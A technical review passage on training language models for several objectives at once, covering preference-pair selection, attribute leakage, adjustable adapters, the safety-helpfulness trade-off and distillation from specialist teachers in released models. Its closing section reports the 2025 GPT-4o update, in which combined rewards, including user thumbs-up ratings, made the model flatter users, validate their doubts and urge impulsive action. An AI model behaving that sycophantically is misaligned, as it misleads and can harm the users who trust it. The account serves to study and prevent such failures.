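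The halo effect is hard to measure precisely. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied essay scores, where human raters' scores for different traits had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74. Much of that correlation reflects real differences in essay quality, so the study subtracted the scores that a statistical model expected and measured the correlation that remained. For the human raters of one essay set, it was at most 0.07 in one analysis, but 0.36 and 0.47 in another that put human and language-model scores on a common scale. The language-model judges had a median of 0.19 on that set. To limit the halo effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has language-model judges assess one criterion at a time in its main tests.

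Length can also be confused with quality. If the preferred answer in every pair is both clearer and longer, a reward for clarity and a reward for length explain the labels equally well. Only pairs in which the clearer answer is shorter can separate them. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness is 0.08, down from 0.20 in HelpSteer. Wang, Dong and colleagues also train their reward model to predict all five ratings instead of only the preferred answer. They argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish it from quality. That is plausible, but verbosity can still influence the helpfulness score even if the model predicts verbosity accurately.

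### Choosing pairs that reflect one criterion

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* tries to remove this ambiguity from preference pairs before training. It starts with a written criterion, such as offering varied ways to rephrase a sentence. One language model writes prompts where the criterion might matter, and a mix of models writes 20 answers to each. A judge then gives every answer two scores from 1 to 10, one for meeting the criterion and one for overall quality. The judge doesn't see the criterion when scoring quality.

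The first check keeps a prompt only if answers that meet the criterion have an average quality score 0.5 to 2 standard deviations higher than answers that don't. A smaller difference suggests that the criterion doesn't matter for that prompt, and a larger one suggests that the comparison is too easy.

The second check applies to individual pairs. Let $\Delta_A$ be the preferred answer's lead on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ its lead on overall quality. The attribution ratio is

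$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

The method discards pairs with a ratio below 0.6. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points on the criterion and 5 on quality, the ratio is 0.4, which suggests that the answer is better mostly for other reasons. In a published example, a user asks for several ways to say "thank you for your help". The preferred answer leads by 4 points on the criterion and 1 on quality, so the ratio is 1.

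The answers can differ in more than one way even when the ratio is 1. The preferred list of thank-yous has ten phrases and the rejected list has five, so a model could learn from this pair to write longer answers.

The method then ranks the remaining pairs by $\text{AR} \times \Delta_B$, which equals the smaller of the two leads. A pair with leads of 5 and 5 therefore ranks far above the thank-you pair, with leads of 4 and 1, even though a larger lead on overall quality leaves more room for other differences. The ranking favours pairs in which the criterion and overall quality clearly agree, which may not be the pairs that best isolate the criterion.

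The table shows what each step added when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO. IFBench tests instruction following, and PLawBench tests legal work.

| Training pairs | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| Random pairs, without a judge | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Neither check | 28.7 | 46.2 |
| Prompt check only | 31.3 | 46.7 |
| Prompt check and ratio threshold | 33.0 | 47.0 |
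| Both checks and the ranking | 35.0 | 47.9 |

The ratio threshold and the ranking together added 3.7 points on IFBench and 1.2 on PLawBench. IFBench has about 300 prompts, so the larger gain is about 11 prompts, and each result comes from one training run. On a medical benchmark, adding the threshold and ranking raised the score from 44.6 to 45.3.

With the full method and 20,000 synthetic pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model beat one trained on 35,000 human-labelled pairs on every general benchmark, including a creative writing test where it scored 74.5 against 59.0. But the two data sets differ in their prompts and answers as well as in how the pairs were chosen, so the attribution ratio may explain little of that lead.

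These benchmarks measure overall performance. They don't show whether training on pairs about one criterion left the model's other qualities unchanged.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A policy with adjustable weights allows a more direct test. *One Policy, Many Styles* trains simulated humanoid robots to walk at a commanded speed, with adjustable weights for five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The researchers raise one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 and reduce the other four so that the total stays at one. They then measure how much each reward changes:

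$$S_{jk} = \frac{\text{change in reward } j}{\text{change in weight } k}$$

Responsiveness is $S_{kk}$, the effect of a weight on its own reward. Leakage is the average absolute value of $S_{jk}$ over the other rewards. Selectivity is average responsiveness divided by average leakage. Suppose that increasing the weight on arm swing by 0.9 raises its own reward by 0.45 and changes the other four by 0.18, −0.09, −0.09 and 0. Responsiveness is then 0.5, leakage is 0.1 and selectivity is 5.

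The leakage measure overstates the unwanted effects. Each of the other weights falls from about 0.24 to 0.01 during the test, so some of the change in the other rewards is what the user asked for.

The study is about robot control, and every method in it trains a single policy, so the results can't show whether specialist policies keep attributes more separate. Combining the signals as rewards corresponds to score fusion, and combining them as advantages resembles GDPO.

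The table gives results from two simulators, averaged over three training runs. Hypervolume is the share of all possible score combinations that at least one tested setting matches or beats on every style.

| Simulator and point of combination | Responsiveness | Leakage | Selectivity | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, reward | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.316 |
| ProtoMotions, advantage | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.109 |
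| ProtoMotions, loss | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.103 |
| ProtoMotions, gradient (PCGrad) | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.104 |
| MimicKit, reward | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.238 |
| MimicKit, advantage | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.298 |
| MimicKit, loss | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 0.290 |

In ProtoMotions, combining at the advantage reduced leakage by 62% but also halved responsiveness. The hypervolumes of 0.316 and 0.109 are what single policies would cover if they scored 0.79 and 0.64, respectively, on all five styles. The robots trained with later combination were also much worse at the walking task, with a task reward of about 0.4 compared with 0.76, so part of their low leakage may come from having learned less.

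Selectivity also varied by style, which the average does not show. Combining at the advantage was more selective for arm swing (6.3 against 4.6) and step width (3.9 against 1.9), less selective for foot clearance (1.7 against 2.7), and no different for energy use.

MimicKit gives better evidence for later combination. Combining at the advantage reduced leakage by 13%, while responsiveness fell by only 5% and the task reward barely changed. Hypervolume rose instead of falling. Later combination also reduced leakage when the robots had to follow changing directions. In a small driving experiment, however, combining at the advantage leaked slightly more than combining at the reward (0.025 against 0.022), but it was the only one of the three methods that responded noticeably to its weights.

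### Why two objectives are not enough

The most closely related language-model studies don't measure leakage in this way. Most of their experiments use two objectives with weights that sum to one, which makes selectivity uninformative. Suppose moving all the weight from harmlessness to helpfulness raises helpfulness by $a$ and lowers harmlessness by $b$. The response is then $a$ and the leakage $b$ when the user raises the helpfulness weight, and these values swap when the user raises the harmlessness weight. Average responsiveness and average leakage are both $(a+b)/2$, so selectivity is always one. Measuring leakage properly requires a third objective or weights that can change independently.

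### Making answers match the requested weights

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, train one language model that takes the desired weight of each objective in its prompt. During training, the model generates two answers for a given set of weights, and a reward model for each objective ranks them. The first part of the loss is a weighted sum of the resulting DPO losses. The second part trains the model to give an answer written for one set of weights a lower probability under another set. Without this second part, the method, MI-EPO, is the same as the earlier MO-ODPO.

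| Task and method | Hypervolume | Match to weights | Spread within a setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives, Alpaca-7B, MO-ODPO | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Two objectives, Alpaca-7B, MI-EPO | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| Two objectives, Qwen3-8B, MO-ODPO | 1.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Two objectives, Qwen3-8B, MI-EPO | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Three objectives, Qwen3-8B, MO-ODPO | 3.12 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Three objectives, Qwen3-8B, MI-EPO | 5.84 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

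MI-EPO did better on every measure, and its rewards under different weights overlapped less. But the measure of how well answers match the weights is the average weighted sum of the rewards, so it also improves if every reward rises at every weight setting.

The spread within a setting is hard to interpret too. It is the determinant of the rewards' covariance matrix, which for two rewards equals $\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The determinant falls if the rewards vary less or become more strongly correlated. If both variances are 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 reduces the determinant from 1 to 0.36. A lower value could therefore mean steadier control or less separable attributes.

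For their experiment with three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humor), Xie, Ban and colleagues report the Pareto front and the best score on each objective. They don't report leakage, which they could have measured, for example, by testing how harmlessness changes when the user asks for more humor.

### One adapter per objective

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give each objective its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. In their method, LambdaMix, the weights of a layer are

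$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + c\,(\lambda_1 B_1A_1 + \lambda_2 B_2A_2)$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen layer, $B_kA_k$ is the adapter for objective $k$ and $c$ is a constant. During training, the same $\lambda$ values mix the adapters and weight the rewards. After training, the user changes $\lambda$ to get a different balance.

They tested 11 settings, from full weight on harmlessness to full weight on helpfulness. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores, and a reversal is a step at which raising an objective's weight lowers that objective's score.

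| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range | Reversals in 10 steps (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1, 0 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3, 2 |
| Linear merging of two specialists | 0.743 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 3, 1 |
| PRISM | 0.696 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 7, 5 |

LambdaMix gave users by far the most control. PRISM's adjustable weights had the intended effects in its own tool-calling test, but in this implementation they hardly changed the scores, and raising the helpfulness weight usually made responses slightly less helpful. LambdaMix had a larger hypervolume than the merged and prompt-controlled models on all four base models tested. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a method that routes between separately trained adapters and their merge scored 0.784, compared with 0.763 for LambdaMix.

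Having an adapter for each objective wasn't enough to produce this control. Varying the adapter mixture during training with equal reward weights reduced the helpfulness range from 1.93 to 0.12. Varying only the reward weights reduced it to 0.14.

The adapters aren't cleanly separated by attribute either, because the combined reward updates every adapter in the current mixture. The helpfulness adapter, for example, also learns from the harmlessness reward. In earlier experiments, nearly perpendicular task vectors did not always have separate effects, so comparing the adapters' weights alone would not show how separable the attributes are.

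One of the baselines could be used to test for leakage between attributes. It adds two specialists' task vectors to the base model with independent coefficients, in 25 combinations. Raising the helpfulness coefficient while holding the harmlessness coefficient constant would show how much the helpfulness specialist affects harmlessness. But Karouzos and Aletras report only hypervolume, ranges and the number of settings on the Pareto front for this baseline.

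A second task shows how scoring rules can create a trade-off. The models solved school mathematics problems while following two instructions about format, length or wording. On Qwen3.6-27B, moving the weight from following instructions to accuracy raised accuracy from 47% to 95% and lowered compliance with the instructions from 98% to 75%. Some instructions limited the whole response to 40 or 60 words, although the prompt also asked the model to think step by step before answering. The drop in compliance is therefore partly due to conflicting requirements.

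### Prompts that require both safety and helpfulness

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the conflict between safety and helpfulness comes partly from training prompts that call for only one of them. They first trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on each objective alone, which shows how training on one affected the other.

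| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |

Safety training lowered helpfulness by about a third of a point for each point of safety gained. Helpfulness training lowered safety by about 0.9 points for each point of helpfulness gained. The two scores use different scales, so these ratios can't be compared with the robots' selectivity, but they are the closest thing to a leakage measurement in these language-model studies.

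Sampling more answers didn't remove the conflict between safety and helpfulness. On safety prompts, over 30% of the model's answers received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 hardly changed the distribution of scores. A refusal may be the only safe answer to a plainly dangerous request, so the model has little chance to learn from these prompts how to be both safe and helpful.

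The MORA method rewrites safety prompts that draw unhelpful answers. A language model combines each prompt with an ordinary question, and the model being trained answers several versions of the result. MORA keeps the versions that produce both safe and unsafe answers, then selects the one with the largest gap in helpfulness reward between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe answer. Those two answers become a preference pair for DPO.

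When Huang and colleagues trained on safety and helpfulness data together, ordinary DPO gave 56.2% harmless answers and a 71.1% helpfulness win rate. The baseline with the best average score, which selects pairs by their rewards, gave 94.0% harmless answers and a 70.1% win rate. MORA reached 96.5% and 79.1%. In a separate test, adding up to 5,000 MORA examples to ordinary safety data raised the helpfulness win rate to about 73%, while the share of harmless answers stayed above 97%.

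MORA's results are single points, with no adjustable weights or Pareto front. It also changes the prompts and the way pairs are selected, so the comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting the prompts. The final tests measure helpfulness on general requests and safety on harmful ones. A model could do well on both tests by recognising which kind of request it has received, even if it couldn't answer safely and usefully when one prompt calls for both.

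## What developers report about released models

The controlled comparisons mostly use small models, but developers' technical reports describe how they train the large models they release. Since late 2025, several developers have moved from mixed reinforcement learning, which trains one model on all domains together, to training specialist models and distilling them into one student. When several qualities apply to the same answer, they still tend to combine them in the reward.

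### Llama 2's rule for two rewards

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict, which makes it hard for one model to judge both. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues describe the rule that joined the two scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is risky or } r_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

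An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety gets a reward of only 0.1, so helpfulness can't make up for a low safety score as it could in a weighted sum. On an ordinary prompt, however, safety scores above 0.15 don't affect the reward, so two equally helpful answers with safety scores of 0.2 and 0.95 get the same reward.

### Mixed reinforcement learning in Nemotron 3 Nano

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA used data mixing across domains and score fusion within chat answers. After fine-tuning the model on example answers, NVIDIA trained it on all the environments at once, each of which is a set of tasks with a way to check the results. The largest environment had 135,000 science and technology questions, and one of the smallest had 690 office tasks. Each batch held a fixed ratio of domains, and the tasks got harder as training went on. NVIDIA then trained the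 model on human-style preferences and finished with another round of mixed training.

NVIDIA says it mixes environments because training on only one often caused lasting declines on other benchmarks, while mixed training steadily improved all of them. It gives no figures for the single-environment runs. Its published comparison is between ordering tasks by difficulty and drawing them at random.

The preference stage shows how a reward for one quality can change another. A judge model scored only the helpfulness of the final answer, yet the hidden reasoning before the answer grew much longer. NVIDIA therefore added two length terms to the helpfulness reward:

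$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}$$

Each $\tilde w$ is one point higher for the shortest response in the group than for the longest, so these terms can change the gap between two responses by at most one point. The judge's helpfulness scores range from 1 to 5. A response can earn another half point for having the shortest reasoning, and another half point for having the shortest answer, but only if its helpfulness is at or above the group's 80th percentile. The same kind of gate worked well in the GDPO experiments. NVIDIA reports that responses became 30% less wordy with no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't separate the gate's effect from that of the ordinary length terms.

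NVIDIA kept mixed training as the main stage for its next model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), but moved software engineering to a separate, later stage. It did this because those tasks took much longer to run and delayed the others, not because the skills conflicted.

### Specialists in MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4

Xiaomi combined separately trained specialist models after reinforcement learning. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a 309-billion-parameter model trained in three stages. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model on example answers, then trained specialist teachers in areas including search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, and finally distilled these teachers into one student. Xiaomi doesn't give the number of teachers. The student can also receive a reward for correct answers during distillation, which gives it a way to surpass its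 teachers.

Xiaomi chose this method to avoid a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. The results only partly support this. In the table, "itself" means that no specialist beat the student's starting point, so a frozen copy of the student was the best teacher.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | How the teacher was trained | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
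| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | Reinforcement learning | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | Reinforcement learning | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | Reinforcement learning | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | Example answers | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | Itself | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | Itself | 86.2 |

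The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the 12 benchmarks in the full comparison. But its creative writing score fell 3.9 points below its starting score, which looks like the see-saw effect that distillation was meant to prevent. In web search, the student gained less than a third of the teacher's advantage. That teacher was trained on example answers, and teachers of this kind also transferred poorly in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

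The MiMo report also plots distillation against reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, and presents distillation as the better method. Most developers offer less of a comparison, but this one covers only mathematics and coding, and the see-saw effect might appear in other skills. Distillation also used specialist models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek made the clearest switch between methods. Its previous model had a mixed reinforcement learning stage, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced that stage entirely with distillation. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each on examples from its domain and then with GRPO, and used them as teachers for one student. The larger of the two released models has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the method works at that scale.

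DeepSeek's formula sums the student's weighted divergences from all the teachers. But DeepSeek says the student learns from whichever teacher suits the task, so in practice the method is closer to routing.

DeepSeek's reason is that mixed reinforcement learning and weight merging often reduce performance. Its description of the pipeline includes no test of either method on the new model. Comparing the finished model with its predecessor wouldn't show whether avoiding these methods helped, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture, size and training data. Before the specialist training, the larger model already scored 55.2 on a test of factual recall, compared with 28.3 for its predecessor.

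### Distillation after mixing in Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA added distillation to its pipeline six months after Nemotron 3 Nano. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it first ran mixed reinforcement learning, then distilled more than ten teachers into the resulting model. It distilled in two rounds and started some of the second-round teachers from the first round's student.

This is consistent with NVIDIA's earlier warning about training on a single environment. A coding specialist that gets worse at chat is a poor model to release, but it can still work well as a teacher if it supervises only coding.

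NVIDIA reported a problem with mixing: each domain gets only a small part of each batch. An equal split of its 512-prompt batches among the 15 areas it lists would have given each area about 34 prompts. This problem differs from conflict between skills, and larger batches or longer training might also solve it.

The table shows seven of the 11 benchmarks on which NVIDIA compared the student before and after distillation. The last column gives the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closed.

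| Benchmark | After mixed training | After distillation | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
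| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

All 11 scores rose, so adding the specialists' skills didn't visibly damage any of these areas. But the teachers had trained on data the student hadn't seen, including solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the gains combine the effects of new data, more training and distillation. A fair comparison would give the same data and computation to a longer mixed run.

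Building teachers separately also caused a problem. NVIDIA developed the teachers and the student in parallel, often with different example answers, and found that ordinary distillation then worked badly. A short "warm-up", in which the student trained on some of the teacher's examples before distillation, made a large difference to two of the three tasks tested:

| Benchmark | Student before | Distilled without warm-up | Distilled with warm-up | Teacher |
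|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

NVIDIA's explanation is that a teacher gives better feedback when the student's attempts resemble the teacher's own. That fits the failures that Kim et al. and Liang et al. saw with distant specialists. But the student may also have learned some of these skills directly from the warm-up examples, and NVIDIA did not include a model that received only the warm-up in its comparison.

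Developers also disagree about how much of the teacher's prediction to use. DeepSeek compares the student and teacher on every possible next token, because comparing them only on the token the student chose gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. NVIDIA found no benefit from the fuller comparison and saw worse results on some agentic tasks, which involve many steps and tool use. It suspects a teacher's full set of probabilities becomes unreliable on text the teacher would rarely write. If so, the better choice may depend on how similar the student and teacher are.

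### How developers train each specialist

Developers can use distillation to combine domains after training a specialist for each, but a specialist may still need several qualities at once. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty, so each specialist's reward balanced accuracy against brevity before distillation.

NVIDIA trained its chat teacher using a judge model that can score an answer on several written principles. The judge then gives an overall score, and only that score becomes the reward. The judge thus fuses the scores itself, without explicit weights that a developer could inspect.

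NVIDIA trained another teacher to follow instructions and express uncertainty. During training, it adjusted the reward for expressing uncertainty to balance accuracy against false claims. It also mixed in general preference data to keep the teacher helpful and prevent overfitting to its narrow tasks. These teachers are specialists only in a loose sense, because each combines several qualities, and distilling them doesn't make those qualities easier to separate.

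### Reports from autumn 2026

Developers were still using distillation in November 2026. The AI company Reflection describes the most detailed recent case in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters and only two teachers, one specialising in reasoning and agentic tasks and the other in conversation, helpfulness and safety.

Reflection first fine-tuned the student on the training examples of two teachers, an agentic teacher and an alignment teacher, and on answers the teachers had written. Fine-tuning alone did not recover both sets of skills, so Reflection added distillation. The agentic teacher supervises all coding and science prompts, and the alignment teacher supervises all safety and conversation prompts. For prompts that need both sets of skills, Reflection picks a teacher at random for each answer. The chance of picking the agentic teacher is 50% for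 instruction following and 60% for some tool-use tasks. On average, this random choice pushes the student towards a weighted product of the two teachers' next-token probabilities.

The student scored below its better teacher on only four of 15 benchmarks. The largest loss was 3.2 points, on a software engineering test. On a simulated banking task, the student scored 35.1, while the alignment teacher that supervised this area scored 26.0. The student may have learned skills useful for this task from the agentic teacher.

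Single-domain benchmarks can't show whether the student combines its teachers' skills or only recognises which teacher to imitate for each prompt. Reflection calls the second possibility "split-braining" and tested for it by putting hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The student's reasoning did not get significantly worse. But while building the test, Reflection found that models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format. They showed the behaviour taught by the alignment teacher only when the prompt looked more clearly like an ordinary conversation.

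Reflection gives no figures for this problem, but its account is some of the most relevant evidence on separability in these reports. A user who wants a correct proof in a particular format needs both teachers' skills in one answer, and the student gets little practice combining them when each kind of prompt goes to its own teacher.

Two smaller projects also used four teachers each. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model about a thousandth the size of Beam. Its developers chose distillation because joint training can produce competing updates, while training on the domains one at a time makes the result depend on their order. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a similar method for a model that carries out engineering tasks.

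Developers may change the method for long tasks, because the student has to generate new attempts throughout distillation, which takes a lot of compute when one attempt involves many tool calls. NVIDIA mostly avoided this by having the student take only a single turn of a longer task. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) proposes training the student on recordings of the specialists' work instead.

### What a developer's choice proves

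A released model proves that a method can work at that scale with that developer's data and engineering, but not that the rejected method would have done worse. Mixing, merging and distillation had similar average scores in Wu and colleagues' controlled experiments, so a developer could probably have built a good model with any of them.

| Report | How it combines domains | Teachers | Reason given | Evidence about alternatives |
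|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Mixed training, in two rounds | None | Training on one environment damaged other skills | Stated without figures |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Distillation | No total given | Improving one skill made others worse | A comparison on mathematics and coding |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Distillation in place of mixed training | More than ten | Mixing and weight merging often reduce performance | No comparison in its account of the pipeline |
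| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Mixed training, then distillation | More than ten | Each domain gets too little of each batch | Scores before and after, with extra data and training |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Distillation | Two | Developers can train and test each expert separately | Fine-tuning alone fell short, without figures |

Reflection's reason is organizational, and such reasons probably matter to other developers too. With specialist models, one team can improve coding while another works on safety, and neither has to wait for a shared training run. Xiaomi lists the ease of adding a new teacher among the advantages of distillation. A large company might reasonably accept slightly lower scores in exchange for this flexibility.

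The reports are also not independent tests of distillation, because Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA all cite Thinking Machines' work on the method, and NVIDIA cites Xiaomi's as well. A method can spread because a well-known model used it, even if nobody has compared it carefully with the alternatives. Developers also have little reason to publish a pipeline that failed.

### The GPT-4o update that became too agreeable

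OpenAI published an account of one combination of rewards that failed. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers, and that the signals' relative weights shape the result. The update it discusses added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with memory changes and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had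 been "holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that each pass testing on their own can still fail when combined. Suppose the original reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.6 points. With all three, it falls behind by 0.2 points and training starts to favour flattery, as the covariance law describes.

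OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. It also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But those trials partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward had trained the model to increase. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good.

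This is direct evidence that combining rewards can cause harm in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI published neither the reward weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the user ratings. It did say that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and that they had probably amplified the shift. A few days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since said it will test models for sycophancy before release and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when other measurements look good.
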